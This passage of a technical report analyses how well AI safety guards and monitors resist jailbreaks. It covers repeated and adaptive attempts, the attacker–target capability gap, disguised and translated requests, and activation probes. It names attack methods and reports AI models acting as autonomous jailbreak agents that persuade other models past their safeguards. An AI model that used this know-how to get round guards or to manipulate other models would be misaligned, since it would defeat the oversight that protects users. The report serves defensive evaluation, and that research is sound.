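For someone choosing a guard, a fourfold training cost probably matters less than the running cost, because the developer pays for training once, while a guard ten times larger needs about ten times the computation on every request. Canale's exponent compares the cost of training both guards to the same level of resistance, so the larger one is worth its higher running cost only if it has some other advantage, such as coping better with attacks that differ slightly from those in its training.

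### Repeated attempts

Attackers can also increase their effort by making more attempts. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n (see the first section).

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.001 of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, 50% in 693, and 63% in 1,000. If better training cuts p to a tenth, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance. That may stop a person typing by hand, but a program can often make the extra attempts with little effort.

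Small differences in the success rate per attempt can mean large differences in the effort an attacker needs. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, and on 3.77% of attacks hidden in material such as emails and webpages. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would need about 1,390 direct attempts for an even chance of at least one success, but only about 18 hidden ones.

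Real attempts rarely meet those conditions. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The last column shows what the formula predicts from the success rate for one attempt.

| Attempts | Measured success | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

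The formula does fairly well at 10 attempts and badly at 100. One likely reason is that some forbidden requests are much harder to get through than others. Suppose half of them succeed with probability 0.002 per attempt and the other half never succeed. The average is still 0.001, but after 1,000 attempts the attacker has broken only 43% of the requests, rather than the 63% expected if all were equally hard, and can never get past 50%.

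*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) found this pattern in attacks on several leading models, using 159 harmful requests. The formula described each request well, but the average success rate over all requests rose more slowly because a few requests had extremely low chances of success. The average rose faster for Llama 3 8B than for the other models because the attacker succeeded on every request within the permitted number of attempts, so there were no very hard requests to slow it.

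Testers can use this variation to predict the success rate after more attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the chance of success varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. If A is the success rate after n attempts, the predicted rate after a larger number N is 1 − (1 − A)(n/N)^α. Testers estimate the exponent α from the data, and it is small when many requests are very hard to break.

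Suppose an attacker breaks 50% of requests within 100 attempts each, and α is 0.4. The predicted share after 1,000 attempts is then 80%. It would be 99.9% if every request were equally easy to break. In tests, predictions of this kind used 100 attempts per request to estimate the result at 1,000, and were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

The same work shows that a ranking based on one attempt can be misleading. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that superficially changed the text was less successful than a rival on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes how exact such predictions can be, arguing that success rates don't follow a clean power law. When only the hardest request in a test set remains, the curve follows the simple formula for that request, so its shape at high numbers of attempts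 partly reflects how small the set is.

Attempts can also fail to be independent because they are too similar. A guard that runs without randomness gives the same text the same score every time, so a thousand copies of one request count as one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) notes more generally that a count of attempts is meaningful only if they are "genuinely different attempts". Attempts can differ because the prompt changes or because the system under attack has some randomness. An output guard may see new text even when the attacker repeats a request, because the guarded model can answer differently each time.

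An attacker who learns from each reply breaks the assumption in the opposite direction, because later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), campaigns of 50,000 static attempts had a success rate of at most 0.2%, while an adaptive search reached 5.0% against Fable 5. Extrapolating from the static attempts would have badly underestimated the adaptive attacker's success rate.

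An attack's chance of success also changes when a developer updates the model. In the same tests, the overall attack success rate fell from 5.76% for Opus 4.8 to 2.72% for Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% for Fable 5.1. An attack that fails today may therefore work on the next release.

### Giving the defender time to reason

A defender can put more computation into each request instead of into training. Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, and a developer can let them do so for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. They did no adversarial training for the tasks in the study.

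Extra reasoning helped most on tasks with a clear right answer. In one, the model had to solve a sum and ignore planted text meant to make it answer 42. For a given amount of attacker effort, the attacker's success rate generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests where the model read a webpage containing planted instructions.

For harmful requests, longer reasoning made the models more resistant to a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks. But another language model that could keep rewriting its requests succeeded within a few attempts, however long the defender reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this mostly to unclear rules. The attacker often removed the harmful purpose and asked for general information. The defender's policy may allow answers to such requests, but the program judging them counted them as successful attacks.

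They also recruited 40 red teamers to attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The red teamers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, 15.6 to 16.8 at the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Their chance of success per attempt roughly halved between the lowest and highest levels, from 9% to 4%. Prompts that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

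Zaremba and colleagues found that an attacker can sometimes make a model reason less, which makes it easier to fool, and that o1-mini was considerably more vulnerable to this than o1-preview. An operator can at least watch for unusually short reasoning.

Those were large commercial models, but smaller ones can also benefit from longer reasoning. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and varied the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens. As the limit increased, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. Its success rate at protecting a secret contained in its instructions rose from about 60% to 80%.

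However, the extra reasoning made little difference on harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every limit. Wu and colleagues suggest that such requests are inherently ambiguous, while in the other tests the prompt specified exactly what to ignore. A guard's job is closer to the ambiguous case, so clearer written rules might help it use reasoning time better, though none of these experiments tested that.

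The benefit of longer reasoning also depends on who can read it. When Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning itself for forbidden content, longer reasoning made models less robust. One 14-billion-parameter model's resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%. The repeated-attempts formula partly explains this, because every extra token is another chance to write something forbidden. A guard that returns only a verdict mostly avoids this problem.

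Later work suggests that reasoning adds to other defences more than it replaces them. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that longer reasoning did little to help a model for text and images resist attacks until the researchers adversarially trained the part that processes images, after which it helped much more. If the same holds for text, a guard with weak adversarial training would gain the least from longer reasoning.

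Results for frontier models also vary by developer. *Safety Paradox* (2026) reports that longer reasoning protected OpenAI's models well against one kind of jailbreak, but gave several other leading models inconsistent protection or made them easier to attack. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine reasoning models under pressure over several turns of conversation. Most resisted significantly better than ordinary chat models, but misleading suggestions worked against all nine. Self-doubt and giving in to social pressure accounted for half of the failures.

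Delay is the main obstacle to having a guard reason before it gives a verdict. Llama Guard 3 8B takes about 29 milliseconds and writes about three tokens per verdict, according to *RealGuard* (2026), so even a short written argument would make its output many times longer. RealGuard reasons in its internal numbers rather than in words, which reduces the number of reasoning tokens by a factor of 82 to 167. At all three sizes tested, it classified requests more accurately and much faster than GuardReasoner, which writes its reasoning out.

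*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a similar guard. It still detected jailbreaks well without writing out its reasoning, and it can produce a written explanation when an operator asks. Both guards underwent only static tests.

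## How the capability gap between attacker and defender predicts success

The experiments so far mostly compared defenders, but a guard's resistance also depends on the attacker, and almost anyone can now use a language model far more capable than a small guard. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, which measures the capability gap in logits, provides the most direct evidence of how much that advantage helps an attacker. Its targets were chat models, so applying its results to guards requires some care.

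### More than 500 pairings

In the study, language models attacked other language models in more than 500 attacker-target pairs. The 29 targets came from different families and varied widely in size and ability. In each pair, the attacker tried to get the target to comply with the first 50 harmful requests in HarmBench, with up to 25 attempts at each. All four kinds of attack were conversational, with the attacker writing ordinary messages as a human red teamer would. Howe and colleagues instead used an attack that searched for strings of tokens that happened to work.

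Red teaming has mostly relied on people who could outthink the model they were testing, an advantage that may not last. The researchers wanted to know what happens when the target becomes more capable than its tester.

More capable models turned out to be better attackers. Success also dropped sharply once the target's ability exceeded the attacker's.

### The fitted line

If a is the attacker's score on MMLU-Pro and t is the target's, the capability gap is

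gap = log(a/(1 − a)) − log(t/(1 − t))

and the line that the researchers fitted is

logit(success) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

Here "success" is the share of requests that the attacker gets through within its 25 attempts. A logit x corresponds to a share of 1/(1 + e^−x).

When attacker and target are equally capable, the gap is 0, the logit of success is −0.79 and the predicted success rate is 31%. An attacker that scores 85% against a target that scores 40% has a gap of 2.14. Multiplying that gap by 1.73 and subtracting 0.79 gives a logit of 2.91, which is a predicted success rate of about 95%. If the two models swap roles, the gap is −2.14, the logit is −4.49 and the predicted rate is about 1%.

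For a target that scores 50%, the formula gives these predictions.

| Attacker's score | Gap | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | −2 | 1% |
| 27% | −1 | 7% |
| 50% | 0 | 31% |
| 73% | 1 | 72% |
| 88% | 2 | 94% |

An attacker that scores about 61% has an even chance of succeeding against this target on a given request. Near that score, a moderate improvement in the attacker greatly raises its chance of success, but the same improvement has little effect at much lower or higher scores.

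Because the formula uses logits, a ten-point lead raises predicted success more near the top of the scale. An attacker scoring 60% against a target scoring 50% has a predicted success rate of 48%, while an attacker scoring 95% against a target scoring 85% has a predicted rate of 79%. As exam scores approach 100%, small differences between models' scores produce large differences in predicted success, and errors in the exam matter more.

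The 31% success rate between equally capable models is the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts at a request. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of only 1.5% per attempt would be enough to produce it. An attacker with 250 attempts would succeed more often than the formula predicts, and one that the operator bans after three attempts would succeed less often.

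Using 50 requests per pair also limits the precision of each result. If a pair's true success rate is 31%, chance alone could easily produce a measured rate anywhere from 18% to 44%. Much of this noise averages out across more than 500 pairs, so the overall trend is far more reliable than any single pair's result. Very low success rates are harder to tell apart, because an attacker with a true rate of either 1% or 0.1% will probably get nothing through in 50 requests. That tenfold difference could matter a lot for the most dangerous requests.

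### The early Llama models

Four targets, the three Llama 2 models and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, were much harder to break than expected from their exam scores, and they resisted attackers far stronger than themselves.

To illustrate how large such an exception can be, suppose a target scores 20% on the exam and an attacker scores 60%. The formula predicts that the attacker will succeed on 91% of requests. If the target's training lowers that to 31%, the target is as resistant as the formula predicts for one that scores 60%.

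The researchers attribute the exceptions to heavy safety tuning. These models are known for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones), and their training probably included attacks made against them.

This is the study's most encouraging result for small guards. Safety training made the early Llama models hard for much more capable models to manipulate, even though they also had to hold a conversation, write code and answer questions about history. A guard has a single task, so its developer can devote all of its training to that. In experiments by Howe and colleagues, adversarial training also protected even the smallest classifiers against the attack used in training.

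Some of the early Llama models' resistance may have come from refusing too readily. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero and would rank first on a test made up only of harmful requests. An operator could not accept such over-refusal in a guard that is allowed to flag at most one harmless request in a thousand. Measuring how much of the resistance would remain at that limit requires testing the models on harmless requests too.

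Their resistance also depends on the conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues got harmful responses to most of their questions from a Llama 2 model by repeating each one at a high randomness setting. So a model that resists a clever attacker at ordinary settings may still fail against a crude one that can change them. Someone attacking a guard through a public chatbot usually can't change the guard's settings, but resistance still shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of a model.

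It also matters whether safety training shifts the line or flattens it. Suppose training subtracts a constant from the logit of success. In the example above, that constant is 3.1, which lowers the success rate of the attacker scoring 60% from 91% to 31%. An attacker scoring 85% would still succeed against the same target on 82% of requests, so training would only have delayed the problem. If training instead makes the line nearly flat, a stronger attacker gains little, and the guard's developer needs to worry much less about the next generation of models. The two cases can look the same when the tested attackers span a narrow range of ability.

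### Greater ability or newer safety training

The formula uses the same coefficient for both models, so adding one logit to the target's ability has the same effect as taking one from the attacker's. But more capable targets also tend to be newer, and developers have usually given newer models better safety training, which may explain part of the apparent benefit of a more capable target.

A smaller experiment partly separates the two. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues, 2026), models pressed one another over five turns to write essays denying established science or history. Stronger attackers generally got more essays, except on topics where the target refused firmly. The study also kept the attacker the same and changed the target.

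| Target | Success with Qwen2.5-7B attacking | Success with Claude Opus 4.7 attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 13% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (older) | 78% | 95% |

The two Qwen3.5 models differ in size by a factor of about 100 but were almost equally hard to persuade. The older model, whose size lies between theirs, gave in to nearly everyone. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that a target's training generation matters more than its size. The older model is probably also less capable, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect of ability. Still, these figures are hard to explain by ability alone, since the hundredfold difference in size mattered so little.

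If a line fitted across many chat models attributes to capability some of the robustness that comes from newer training, it will overestimate the risk to a small guard with up-to-date training.

The same experiment provides mixed evidence that more capable attackers succeed more often. Against Qwen3.5-397B, the success rate rose from 10% with the weakest of five attackers to 40% with the strongest, Claude Opus 4.7. The other three attackers were different sizes of Qwen3.5, and each succeeded 27% or 28% of the time, although the largest had about 100 times as many parameters as the smallest. Each of these figures comes from 60 conversations, ten on each of six topics. Opus got 24 essays and the largest Qwen got 17, a difference that could be chance. The gap between the weakest attacker, which got 6 essays, and the rest is less likely to be chance.

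On two of the six topics, Holocaust denial and racial differences in intelligence, the reported success rate against Qwen3.5-397B was zero for every attacker. This was partly because none of the Qwen3.5 attackers would request an essay denying the Holocaust, so those conversations didn't test the target's resistance. Opus almost always made the request, but it got no essays on either topic. Attackers did get essays from the older Qwen2.5-7B on even the hardest topics, which suggests that Qwen3.5-397B's resistance came from its training and not from the topics.

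These results look like the flattened line described above, where a better attacker gains nothing. But the evidence is thin, because zero successes in ten conversations is compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%. An attacker with hundreds of attempts would need a much lower rate than that to succeed at least once.

Contests between two copies of the same model are a useful check on the formula, because the capability gap is zero whichever exam is used to measure it. Nogueira et al. ran three such contests between frontier models. Opus 4.7 persuaded itself in 65% of conversations, Qwen3.5-397B in 28% and Grok 4.20 in none. The average matches the 31% that the formula predicts for equals, but this is a coincidence, since the task and the number of attempts were different. The range of 0% to 65% is more informative, because the three models have roughly the same general ability and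 each faced an equal.

Opus was both the strongest attacker and the easiest target, so being good at persuading doesn't seem to make a model resistant to persuasion. As a target, Opus sometimes wrote the essay at the first request, and on climate change it often insisted on a note saying that the text was one-sided. The judge counted these essays as successful attacks, though a developer might consider some of them acceptable.

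### What makes a model good at attacking

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* found that attackers that did well on the social science parts of MMLU-Pro, such as psychology, tended to succeed more often. It concludes that developers should measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are.

A link between social science knowledge and attack skill is plausible, because these attacks worked through conversation. But a correlation across existing models can't show that social knowledge causes the skill. Models that do well in psychology usually do well in physics and law too, since a larger model with better training data improves at nearly everything. Attack skill could depend on another ability that improves at the same time, such as following long instructions or adjusting a plan after a refusal. To show that social knowledge is the cause, researchers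 would have to improve it in one copy of a model, leave the other abilities unchanged, and find that this copy attacks better.

Other attackers have failed for reasons that a test of academic knowledge would not reveal. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, found that reasoning models could get past the safety training of many widely used chat models with no human help beyond their initial instructions. The study tested four attackers against nine targets on 70 requests. For 90% of the requests, DeepSeek-R1 got at least one target to give an answer with the highest harm grade. Qwen3 235B did so for only 13%. It often told the target what it was planning, and sometimes lost track of its role and began defending against the attack it was supposed to carry out.

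Grok 4.20 is a similar case. In the essay experiment it succeeded in 12% of conversations, compared with 34% for Qwen3.5-397B and 41% for Opus, even though Nogueira and colleagues place all three at the frontier. Grok made the request every time, so its lower success rate was not due to unwillingness.

An attacker's willingness to attack does affect other comparisons. When a model refuses to attack, its low success rate may understate what it could do if someone removed its safety training, as Guo and colleagues did with GPT-5. A developer who tests a guard only against off-the-shelf models may therefore underestimate the danger from modified versions of them.

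The best-known figure from the reasoning-model study, an overall success rate of 97%, counts a request as broken if the attack succeeded in any of 36 conversations, one for each pairing of attacker and target. For individual targets, counting a success by any of the four attackers, the rate ranged from 3% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 90% for DeepSeek-V3. Llama 3.1 70B, an ordinary chat model from 2024, resisted attacks about as well as o4-mini, a newer reasoning model, with attack success rates of 33% and 34%. As with the early Llama models, the developer's safety training seems to have made up for much of the model's lower capability.

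### From chat models to guards

Putting a small guard's exam score into the formula can't establish that the guard has no chance, because that conclusion depends on several assumptions, any of which could be wrong.

The targets in the 500 or more pairings had to answer requests, while a guard only has to judge them. Developers train chat models to be both helpful and safe, and an attacker can exploit the conflict between those aims, but a guard doesn't have to please a user. A guard also gives an attacker less feedback, since a block is much less informative than a written refusal. Losing that feedback could be a serious handicap, as it was for the attackers that Jain and colleagues tested.

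To succeed against a guarded system, an attack also has to get a request past the guard and then get a useful answer from the guarded model. If each step works on 30% of requests and the two are independent, the attack succeeds on only 9%. They may not be independent, since a disguise that hides a request's purpose from one model may hide it from the other. But a heavy disguise can also make the answer worse, as Sharma and colleagues observed.

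The same attack success rate can mean much more harm when the weak model is a guard rather than a chat model. An attacker who gets past a weak guard may get an answer from the far more capable model behind it, whereas one who manipulates a weak chat model gets only that model's answer, which may be wrong or too vague to use.

A second assumption is that an exam score measures the relevant ability in the defender. Many guards can't meaningfully take MMLU-Pro because they output only a verdict. The exam is multiple choice, usually with ten options, so a model that guesses scores about 10%. With that score for the guard and 85% for the attacker, the formula predicts that 99.8% of attacks will succeed. It would predict the same for a guard trained on a huge collection of jailbreaks and for one with no training, so an operator can't use the prediction to judge either one. Using the score of the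 chat model underlying the guard would avoid the guessing problem but ignore everything the guard learned afterwards.

The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62% on MMLU-Pro, well below current models, so the earlier example of an attacker scoring 85% is an extrapolation. An attacker scoring 62% has the same gap of 2.14 only against a target scoring about 16%. The prediction of 95% therefore assumes that a gap between two strong models has the same effect as an equal gap between two weaker ones, which may not be true. Very capable attackers might find kinds of manipulation that weaker ones never tried, or their extra ability might be mostly in mathematics and science and add little to their skill at persuasion. Trials in which frontier models attack a deployed guard are better evidence than any extrapolation.

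Finally, using a single line means assuming that defenders with the same score are about equally well trained. That assumption failed badly for the early Llama chat models, and guards probably vary even more. The ten open guards Young tested caught between about a fifth and more than four-fifths of harmful prompts, with no attacker adapting to them.

It would be better to fit a separate line for each guard. A developer could take half a dozen attackers of different ability, remove their reluctance to attack, give each the same number of attempts, and hold the guard's false-positive rate fixed. The height of the line would show how well the guard resists today's attackers, and the slope would show how much that resistance would fall as attackers improve. None of the studies above did this for a guard.

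The slope matters because operators keep guards small to save computation. Replacing a chatbot with a more capable model narrows the gap between the chatbot and its attackers, but not the gap between those attackers and a guard that stays the same size. Suppose the chat-model formula held for a guard equivalent to a target scoring 40%. As the best available attacker improved from 40% to 62% and then to 85%, the predicted success rate would rise from 31% to 68% to 95% with no change in the guard. To offset the second improvement alone, better training would have to cut the odds of a successful attack to less than an eighth of what they were.

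## When the guard cannot understand what the guarded model understands

Besides the capability gap between attacker and defender described in the previous section, there can be a gap between the guard and the model it protects. An attacker doesn't have to be especially capable to exploit it. If someone writes a request in a form that the guarded model can read but the guard can't, the guard may classify it as harmless and the model may answer it.

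A small guard can judge only what it can interpret, and the larger model it guards can interpret more. Some harmful exchanges will therefore look harmless to the guard even though the guarded model understands them.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a mathematical version of this. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which anyone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a set amount of computation. The guarded model runs long enough to solve the puzzle and follow the harmful instruction inside, but a guard that runs much faster can't tell the puzzle from an innocent request. The result assumes that such puzzles exist and relies on a model contrived to behave this way. It shows that no fast guard working from the outside can protect every possible model, but it doesn't show how often guards fail in practice.

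### Messages the guard cannot read

Some failures of interpretation have little to do with how capable the guard is. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed five guards, one at a time, in front of models that accept both text and images. Four of the guards read only text and blocked none of the harmful requests contained in images. When the guarded model first transcribed the image into text that the guards could read, the same guards' block rates rose to between 67% and 90%.

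Disguised text is a more direct test of understanding. The guards blocked 97.4% of plainly worded harmful requests but only 43.4% of the same requests in one disguised format. Llama Guard 3 was the exception and blocked 94% in both forms. It seems to have reacted to the disguise itself, because it also flagged 61% of harmless requests in that format, compared with 10% in plain language.

This exception exposes a weak step in the argument. A guard can treat a message it can't interpret as suspicious instead of harmless. The harm to ordinary users depends on how many of them send such messages. Hardly anyone writes to a chatbot in cipher, so blocking ciphers does little harm, but blocking computer code or Swahili would affect many people.

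There is good evidence that larger models can interpret more kinds of disguised text. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five Claude models science questions in 28 jailbreak formats. Opus 4.5 could decode several disguises that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not. The comparison is realistic because Cunningham and colleagues built a guard from Haiku 4.5 and used it to protect Opus 4.

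Training may still teach a small guard to recognise a disguise that it can't decode. When Zhu and colleagues tried the 28 formats on 25 harmful biology prompts, most formats almost never got past Anthropic's deployed guard. But at least one complex disguise got past it on 52% to 92% of the prompts, depending on the guarded model.

### A change of language

An unfamiliar language can confuse a guard even when nobody is trying to disguise anything. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested guards that check each action an AI agent proposes, such as sending an email, before the agent carries it out. They took 1,220 proposed actions, 352 of them unsafe, and translated the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. The proposed action, the agent's history and the correct verdict stayed the same.

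Some guards change their verdicts from run to run or after a trivial edit, so the researchers made a version of each request that differed only in spacing and subtracted the verdict changes it caused. They also reworded each request in English in six ways to separate the effect of language from the effect of wording.

Among guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translation changed more verdicts when the language was rarer, from an average of 1.5% in French to 4.4% in Amharic. Rewording the request in English had less effect. The share of attacks caught fell by a statistically significant amount only in guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while open guards with 12 to 30 billion tended to block more harmless steps. The table shows some of the results for Amharic, with changes in percentage points.

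| Guard | Attacks caught in English | Harmless steps blocked in English | Change in attacks caught | Change in harmless steps blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 98.9% | 37.1% | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| TS-Guard (7.6B) | 89.2% | 7.1% | +0.3 | +1.8 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.0% | 17.2% | −7.4 | −1.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 100% | 30.3% | 0.0 | +2.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 100% | 35.0% | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 97.7% | 33.8% | +1.7 | +5.0 |
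| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.7% | 1.2% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

There were several exceptions. TS-Guard, which was trained specifically to judge agents' actions, over-blocked like the larger guards. ShieldAgent, another specialised guard with 7 billion parameters, blocked fewer harmless steps in every foreign language and caught about as many attacks as before. Qwen 3.8 27B and the frontier models hardly changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts even when the researchers removed the user's request, so it was apparently judging from the agent's history and proposed action alone.

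The pattern may also depend as much on how readily a guard blocks as on its size. Gemma 4 12B and Qwen 3.8 27B caught every attack in English but blocked about a third of harmless steps. A guard that strict can block a little less readily and still catch every attack. Qwen 3.5 4B is one of the smallest guards but just as strict, and it didn't miss more attacks than in English either. The guards that did miss more had caught only 41% to 86% of attacks in English.

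The study tests the argument about understanding only indirectly, because the dangerous action stayed readable throughout. Some guards changed their verdicts mostly where the agent's notes repeated the request in English, which suggests they reacted to a mismatch between languages and not to a request they couldn't read. The damage also varied widely between requests. Translating one request for a Paris hotel into Turkish raised the share of its steps that TS-Guard blocked from 12% to 92%. With only 58 different requests in the study, a few like this can strongly affect an average.

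### What a disguise costs the attacker

A disguise that hides a request from the guard also makes it harder for the guarded model to answer well. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right, but it got 32.3% and 49% under two disguised formats. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the first disguise removed most of the model's ability to answer the questions.

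*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) named this loss in answer quality. If the loss were always large, the gap between the guard and the guarded model would matter much less, because an attacker who got past the guard would receive poor answers.

More capable models lose less of their performance when jailbroken. Zhu and colleagues found that their 28 jailbreaks reduced Haiku 4.5's scores on five biology and science benchmarks by an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at its maximum thinking setting. Even when jailbroken, it scored higher on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. For each format, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

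The argument that disguising a question makes the guarded model's answer worse is weakest where the gap in understanding between the guard and the guarded model is widest. A more capable guarded model decodes a disguise more easily, so it has more of its ability left for the question. If the guarded model improves while the guard stays the same, the attacker can choose from more disguises, and each one degrades the answer less.

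The loss remains substantial on some tasks. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of reasoning, and 12.0% on a biology test that mostly requires recall. In a preliminary test on an agent task, a version of Opus 4.6 lost an average of 40% under some of the jailbreaks. All these tests used harmless questions, and the researchers assume the loss would be similar on harmful ones.

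An attack can also leave the guarded model's performance almost intact. An automated method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking reduced Opus 4.6's scores by only 2%, and got 92% to 100% of the 25 harmful prompts past Anthropic's guard. Zhu and colleagues suspect that it misleads the guard without altering the question. If so, a guard can fail on a request it should be able to understand, and closing the gap in understanding would not be enough to stop such attacks.

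### Reading the request and answer together

One possible remedy is for the guarded model to restate each request in plain words for the guard. Zhang and colleagues built such a system, but it did little against an attacker who could choose the best of eleven disguises for each request. The attacker succeeded on 66% of requests against the best guard alone and on 68% when the restatement was added.

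When the guard checked the text both before and after the rewording, the success rate fell to between 43% and 69%, depending on the guard. Most of the resulting systems refused 83% to 91% of the harmless requests in a benchmark. Those requests were designed to resemble harmful ones, and one of the guarded models refused about a quarter of them even without a guard. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic would therefore be lower, but it would have to be far lower to be acceptable.

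An exchange classifier doesn't need disguised requests to be reworded separately, because the start of the guarded model's answer often reveals what the request means. The classifier first scores the request alone, then scores the request and the answer so far together every few tokens, reusing its earlier computation. Cunningham and colleagues found that their existing input guard could do this without special training.

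Giving the guard the request along with the answer helps it detect harm in answers written in code words. But if it can't interpret either one, it may still miss the harm.

### Reading the guarded model's activations

A probe instead uses the activations the guarded model produces as it processes the text. At each token, it multiplies every activation by a learned weight, then adds up the products and a constant. The total is a logit, which the probe converts into a probability that the exchange is harmful. A weight is positive if a high activation tends to accompany harmful content, and negative if it tends to accompany harmless content.

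One odd token could produce a high score by chance and block a harmless answer, so Cunningham and colleagues averaged the logits over 16 neighbouring tokens during training. Only a run of suspicious tokens would then produce a high score. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives the most recent tokens the most weight, so it needs to store only one number.

Most harmful exchanges begin harmlessly, which also complicates training. Suppose two conversations open with the same chemistry question and only one goes on to describe a weapon. The training label covers the whole exchange, so ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm for the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful. Training then penalized the probe only lightly for scoring the opening as harmless, but heavily for a confident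 false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange. Averaging and weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best.

A probe needs little compute. On the 27-billion-parameter model in the researchers' estimate, it reads 4,096 activations at each of 46 layers, or about 188,000 numbers per token. Multiplying and adding once for each number takes the 377,000 operations mentioned in the first section. The separate 4-billion-parameter guard needs roughly 21,000 times as many because it has to process the text from scratch.

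Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 against about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red teamers whose work they had kept out of the training data. They set every guard to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations. When the probe used activations from all layers, the attack success rate was about 1.4%, slightly higher than with the guard built from Haiku 4.5 but lower than with a guard a third the size. The probe did worse with fewer layers, and it flagged more harmless science requests than the text guards did.

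The probe and the text guards tended to make different mistakes, which makes them useful together. If two guards each miss 2% of attacks, 2% get past both when they miss the same ones, but only 0.04% do when their misses are independent. The real guards fell in between, but the probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku 4.5 guard's scores than the two text guards' scores agreed with each other. Averaging the logits of the probe and the Haiku 4.5 guard gave a much lower attack success rate than using either alone, and a lower rate than combining the two text guards. The researchers chose the weights for the average on the test data, which makes the result look slightly better than it is, but equal weights did almost as well.

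### How much understanding a probe borrows

Newer probes have beaten large text monitors on some tasks. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters that keeps a memory of earlier tokens. It caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in long agent sessions, while Kimi K3, a general-purpose model that read the text, caught 72.7%. Both monitors were set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate calibration set.

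This comparison doesn't show that activations contain more information than text, because the probe was trained on about a million labelled passages, while Kimi K3 worked only from written instructions. On short, isolated requests, Kimi K3 and two other text monitors did better than the probe at low false-positive rates.

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at where a monitor's advantage comes from. The monitors had to detect whether a hint from the user, or an instruction planted in a tool's output, had changed a model's answer. Some used activations from the original run, while others used activations from the same model as it reread an altered version of the conversation. Monitors using the original activations scored at most 0.014 higher than the best alternative, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing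 and 1 is perfect.

The exact activations therefore seem to matter little, at least on those tasks. But every monitor relied on the same large model to read the conversation, so the result doesn't show that a small guard could read it equally well. Probing the original activations also avoids a second run of the large model, because the guarded model has already computed them.

### What a probe cannot fix

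A probe can only use patterns it has learned to recognise. The guarded model may understand a new kind of attack but represent it in a way that the probe's training never covered. A similar limitation may explain why open guards did much worse on Young's unpublished prompts.

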